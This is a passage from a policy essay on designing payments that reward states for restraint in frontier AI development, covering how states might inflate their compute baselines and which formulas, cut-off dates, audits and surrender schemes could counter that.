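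They first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks participants had nothing to do, and in others the app offered a random payment for one habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Payments affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. People also differed, as Frankel and Kartik's model requires. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change habits as someone at the 10th.

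The economists then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary formula, fitted to the weeks without rewards, or to a robust formula that allowed for manipulation. They told some people the formula but not others. To estimate income, the ordinary formula added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust formula kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on texts to 0.11 cents, because texts are easy to change.

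| Situation | Typical error, ordinary formula | Typical error, robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their habits (calculated) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| People don't know the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People know the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust formula was slightly less accurate on unmanipulated data but 11% more accurate once people knew how it worked. Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%, but if the lender switched to the robust formula at disclosure, the error rose by 9%. These figures combine formulas for income, intelligence and several other characteristics. For income alone, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

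Even the robust formula had a typical error of $4.13, larger than the average payment of $3.54, because phone habits explained only about 3% of the differences in income. Allowing for manipulation doesn't make a weak proxy accurate, and the number of chips is a weak proxy among the states that could plausibly try for the frontier. The economists' model also overestimated how much people would exploit the ordinary formula once it was disclosed, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

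Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well in Kenya, where people who didn't know it often changed their habits in the wrong direction. A treaty can't rely on secrecy, because the states that negotiate it will know every coefficient.

Revising the formula after each round is a common alternative in industry. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, repeated revision came close to the robust formula after about four rounds and then got worse. With one revision per five-year agreement, four rounds would take 20 years. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), includes an artificial example in which revision takes around a thousand rounds to match the robust formula. When each revision used only the latest data, the formula kept swinging between high and low weights. A payer for AI restraint would struggle to revise the formula at all, because it never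 finds out what a state would have built.

A payer can't run weekly experiments on governments either. The economists tried a cheaper method and asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but even rough estimates can help. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a formula based on the guesses would have achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement for income, though none for intelligence.

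Björkegren and colleagues also suggest estimating these costs from market prices, which is easier for data centres than for phone habits. The table uses the prices and the Colossus 2 power ratio from the earlier sections.

| Way to raise the measure | Cost per H100e credited |
|---|---|
| Install chips in a new hall and leave them idle | $32,300 |
| Buy B200s and leave them in their boxes | $14,600 |
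| Build an empty hall | $10,200 |
| Waste electricity for a year | $450 |
| Sign an oversized grid contract | Almost nothing |

A formula built on the Kenyan principle would put most weight on installed chips and very little on metered or contracted power. But the cost estimates hold only if the state recovers nothing. If it can rent out its idle chips, the $32,300 may fall to zero, which would make installed chips as easy to inflate as grid contracts.

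### Cut-off dates in the past

If the formula counts only the chips a state held before anyone announced talks, the state cannot buy more chips to raise its payment. The American refrigerant allowances worked the same way, using output from years that had already ended.

It doesn't rule out lying about the past, which is harder to check than the present. Inspectors can't visit a data hall as it was two years ago, and a chip's cryptographic key identifies the chip but doesn't show where it used to be. The payer would have to rely on manufacturers' sales records, archived satellite images and other countries' customs data. Nobody produced this evidence with a restraint payment in mind, which is an advantage, but it covers domestically made chips badly. A state could also claim to have had a secret military cluster at the time that it has since dismantled.

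The date of the count is also open to dispute. The *AI 2040* scenario promised data centres and a share of AI wealth to cooperative countries in July 2026, so a cautious payer might want a date before that, even if official talks began much later. The count would then be badly out of date by the time a deal was signed. If State B's stock doubles every year, a count from two years before signing would credit it with 12,500 H100e instead of 50,000 and cut its payment from $100 million to $25 million.

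The payer could multiply every state's old count by the growth in world compute since the cut-off. Because the multiplier is the same for everyone, a state gains almost nothing by buying more chips itself. State B would get its $100 million back if it had grown at the world rate, but a state that had grown faster would still lose. The payer could help such states by also counting chips they had on firm order at the cut-off, if they had already paid a large deposit and the manufacturer confirmed it.

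Setting the baseline at a past date protects only the first agreement. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and countries that expected a new baseline could spend them buying chips. The payer could promise to use the original date again, but by the next agreement the count would be at least five years old, and the pressure to replace it would be hard to resist.

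### Averages, caps and falling rates

Averaging the count over several years reduces what a state gains from a last-minute purchase. With a three-year average, a chip that arrives in the final year adds a third of a chip to the baseline, so a rate of $2,000 per chip pays about $670 for it. But this works only if some of the years are already over. Chinese refrigerant producers had a three-year baseline and raised their output in all three years. An average also understates the capacity of any state that is growing honestly.

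Under a falling rate, the payer offers less for additional chips. Suppose it offers $2,000 for each of the first 100,000 H100e, $1,000 for each of the next 200,000 and $500 for each one after that. The table shows both designs before and after States B and C rush to buy chips. Each state ends up with 226,000 H100e in the final year, the same number as when they competed for a shared pool.

| | State A | State B | State C |
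|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $2,000, before buying | $1,000m | $100m | $4m |
| Flat $2,000, after buying | $1,000m | $452m | $452m |
| Three-year average, after buying | $1,000m | $217m | $153m |
| Falling rate, before buying | $500m | $100m | $4m |
| Falling rate, after buying | $500m | $326m | $326m |

The average removes about two-thirds of what the buyers gain. The falling rate removes only about a third, because small states still get the full $2,000 rate for the first chips they add. Its main effect is to halve State A's payment to $500 million, which State A won't accept if its option is worth $1 billion.

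Falling rates also reward states for moving chips between them. State A could ship 50,000 H100e to State B before the count. State A would lose $25 million and State B would gain $100 million, so they could split a $75 million profit without adding any chips. An ownership rule would stop a simple loan but not a sale with a promise to buy the chips back.

A cap limits the largest possible overpayment. The Kenyan app never paid more than 1,000 shillings a week. A cap of 300,000 H100e would stop State A from gaining anything by adding chips, but it would also exclude 200,000 of its existing chips from payment. A limit on growth would suit restraint payments better. If the payer counted no more than 50% growth a year, State C could raise its baseline only from 2,000 to 3,000 in the final year and would gain just $2 million. But a country that had honestly opened its first large data centre that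 year would lose nearly all of its claim.

### Requiring chips, power and imports to agree

If the payer checks declared chips against electricity supply and imports, a state that overstates its chips must also fake evidence of the other two. Suppose State B owns 50,000 H100e but declares 150,000, and the payer estimates 52,000 from its power supply and 48,000 from foreign export records. Paying for the average of the three figures, about 83,000, would still cover 33,000 chips that don't exist. Paying for the lowest figure would leave out 2,000 real chips and underpay State B by $4 million.

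Using the lowest figure is also unfair to honest states. If three independent estimates each have a typical error of 10%, the lowest will be about 8.5% below the truth on average, which would cost State A $85 million. The middle figure is a better choice because it is right on average when everyone is honest, and State B would have to falsify two of the three records to move it far. In this example, the middle figure is 52,000.

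This protection depends on the records being independent. The power estimate depends on assuming which chips a site uses, so a state that passed off Huawei chips as Nvidia's newest would raise both its chip count and its power-based estimate. Import records miss domestic production. The state may also control the source of the records. Frey (2021), in *Governments Manipulate Data*, writes that governments widely manipulate official statistics and recommends measures they find hard to control, such as satellite measurements of light at night. For accelerators, the equivalents are cooling equipment in satellite images and the sales records of foreign manufacturers.

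The people who run a data centre are another source of information. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, and three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, unlike the methods based on chips and sensors. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Large-scale inflation needs many accomplices to install the fake servers, change the labels and sign the invoices, and a payer could offer any of them a reward and a visa to report it.

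Comparing records does nothing about real purchases. If State C bought 224,000 H100e and the power to run them, all three figures would agree.

### Audits with repayment

Repayment alone doesn't deter false claims. Suppose State B falsely declares 10,000 H100e, which raises its payment by $20 million, and an audit has a 25% chance of catching it. If State B only has to return the $20 million when caught, it still gains $15 million on average. To remove that gain, the payer would have to demand at least four times the overpayment, or $80 million.

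A payer can rarely collect a fine from a government, so it should hold money back. It could pay in yearly instalments and put the last one or two in a trust fund, to be released after a final audit. But states value delayed and uncertain money less, and Ecuador's experience with its donors gives them some reason to, so the payer would probably have to offer more in total.

Losing the whole payment is a far stronger threat. With $1 billion at stake, even a 2% chance of detection would offset a gain of $20 million. But if the payer cancels the payment, State A has no reason left to hold back, and State A knows the payer would then lose the restraint it wanted. The threat is weakest against the states with the most valuable options, so a payer might enforce the rules strictly only against the small ones. A threat to withhold money already held by a neutral trustee is more credible, since the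 payer can withhold part of it without ending the agreement.

Audits during the term also let the payer discourage resale by lowering a state's baseline whenever a counted chip leaves. The state then has to keep its chips for the full five years to keep its full payment. For the $20,000 chip that a state leaves idle and sells at 20% less for each year of age, this raises the break-even payment from $1,100 a year to about $3,400. The rule has no effect on a state that rents out its chips and meant to keep them anyway. Honest states would need permission to replace worn-out hardware.

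### Paying for chips surrendered or switched off

The payer could buy a state's chips instead of paying the state according to what it owns. Suppose an H100e costs $20,000 new and $15,000 second-hand, and the payer offers $17,000. An owner gains $2,000 by surrendering a chip instead of selling it, but a state that bought a new chip to surrender it would lose $3,000. The three states would gain the same $1,000 million, $100 million and $4 million as at the flat rate, but they would not be rewarded for buying more chips.

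The price offered for surrendered chips would have to follow the second-hand market. At the 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, an H100e can earn about $12,400 a year after running costs. If the offer stayed at $17,000, a state could buy a chip for $20,000, rent it out for a year, surrender it and make a profit of more than $9,000. When chips are scarce and used ones cost nearly as much as new ones, any price high enough to persuade owners to surrender chips may also encourage new purchases.

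The payer also needs much more money up front. State A's chips would cost $8.5 billion, though the payer could recover $7.5 billion by selling them to buyers under the agreement's supervision. State A would also lose the chips that run its hospitals and banks, so a premium of $2,000 is probably too small to persuade it. A surrender scheme therefore suits states with more chips than they need for permitted uses. Those states would presumably hand over their oldest and slowest chip models first, so the payer has to set a separate price for each model.

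A state could surrender accelerators and spend the $8.5 billion on new ones the next day, so the agreement has to limit what the state may own afterwards. Export controls would help to enforce that limit.

Switching chips off under seal is less drastic, and a state can reverse it when the agreement ends. That makes it easier to accept but worth less to the payer. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. But a state that broke the seals in a finished data centre could restart its chips within days, while a member that withdrew in response would have to wait four months.

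The payment for switching off a chip has to cover what the chip would have earned. If the payment were $2,000 a year, nobody would switch off a chip that earns $12,400, but the owners of idle chips would gladly accept. The payer would end up with many sealed machines and hardly any reduction in use. To get State A's working chips switched off, it would have to pay about $6.2 billion a year, 31 times the $200 million State A receives at the flat rate.

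### Latecomers, strong states and payment in chips

A past cut-off date favours countries that built early. State C would receive $4 million even if its plan for a million H100e was sincere, while State A would collect $1 billion because it started sooner. Many latecomers are poorer countries that had no chance to build earlier, and they could fairly complain that the agreement makes their disadvantage permanent and pays the countries that were ahead of them.

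One answer is that a restraint payment compensates a state for what it gives up during the term, and a country with few chips probably gives up little in five years. But this is much less convincing for a country such as India, where analysts expect rapid growth in that time. Later baseline years, like India's under the refrigerant treaty, would help real latecomers but also give them time to raise their counts.

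Another answer is to keep the formula and help latecomers with a separate fund based on income and population. Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure and AI applications for development to be promising, low-risk forms of help that donors could start funding immediately. Payments from such a fund would be hard to inflate, but they would not give a country any control over the technology. Dennis and colleagues also want poorer countries to take part in decisions about how to govern AI. For restraint payments, those decisions would have to include the choice of cut-off date.

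The opposite complaint is that any formula based on compute gives the most money to the states with the most compute. With 72% of world compute, the United States would receive $7.2 billion of a $10 billion pool. If it were also the main payer, it would mostly be paying itself. A sensible agreement would exclude the leading powers from the payments, since their reward is each other's restraint, and divide the money among the other states, though the strongest of these would still get the largest share.

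In economic terms, the price depends on the value of the option a state gives up, so a payer who wants State A to stop has to offer it enough. This is correct about the bargain, but it leaves a moral objection and a practical one. The states that did most to create the danger receive the largest payments, and others may conclude that an AI programme is a good way to get paid. Falling rates narrow the gap between States A and B from ten to one to five to one, and the 0.59 weight narrows it to about three and a half to one, but both make State A more likely to refuse.

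Paying in chips creates another problem if the payer updates the baselines, because the chips from one payment increase the next. State B's $100 million would buy 5,000 H100e at $20,000 each. At the next count, State B would have 55,000 H100e and a claim to $110 million, which would buy 5,500 more. Its stock would grow by 10% with every agreement, even if it never bought a chip itself. At $31,250 per H100e, the rate from the example in which training methods improve for three years, State B would receive more than 1.5 new H100e for each one it owned.

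Even if the payer records the serial numbers of the chips it hands over and leaves them out of later counts, the gift can still raise those counts, because it frees State B's money to buy other chips. If State B had planned to buy 5,000 chips for its hospitals, it can use the free ones there and spend its own budget on 5,000 others, which do count. To correct for this, the payer would have to know what State B would have bought without the gift, and would have to rely on declared plans again.

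Access to computing in another country avoids this under a location rule, since the chips never enter State B. A use rule would count them unless the treaty excluded them. The provider can also cut off access if State B breaks the agreement, which the payer would see as an advantage but State B might not. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to force weaker ones into unrelated concessions, and a government that has given up its own AI programme would find it especially hard to refuse. Cash has neither problem, as long as the treaty limits how many chips State B can buy with it.
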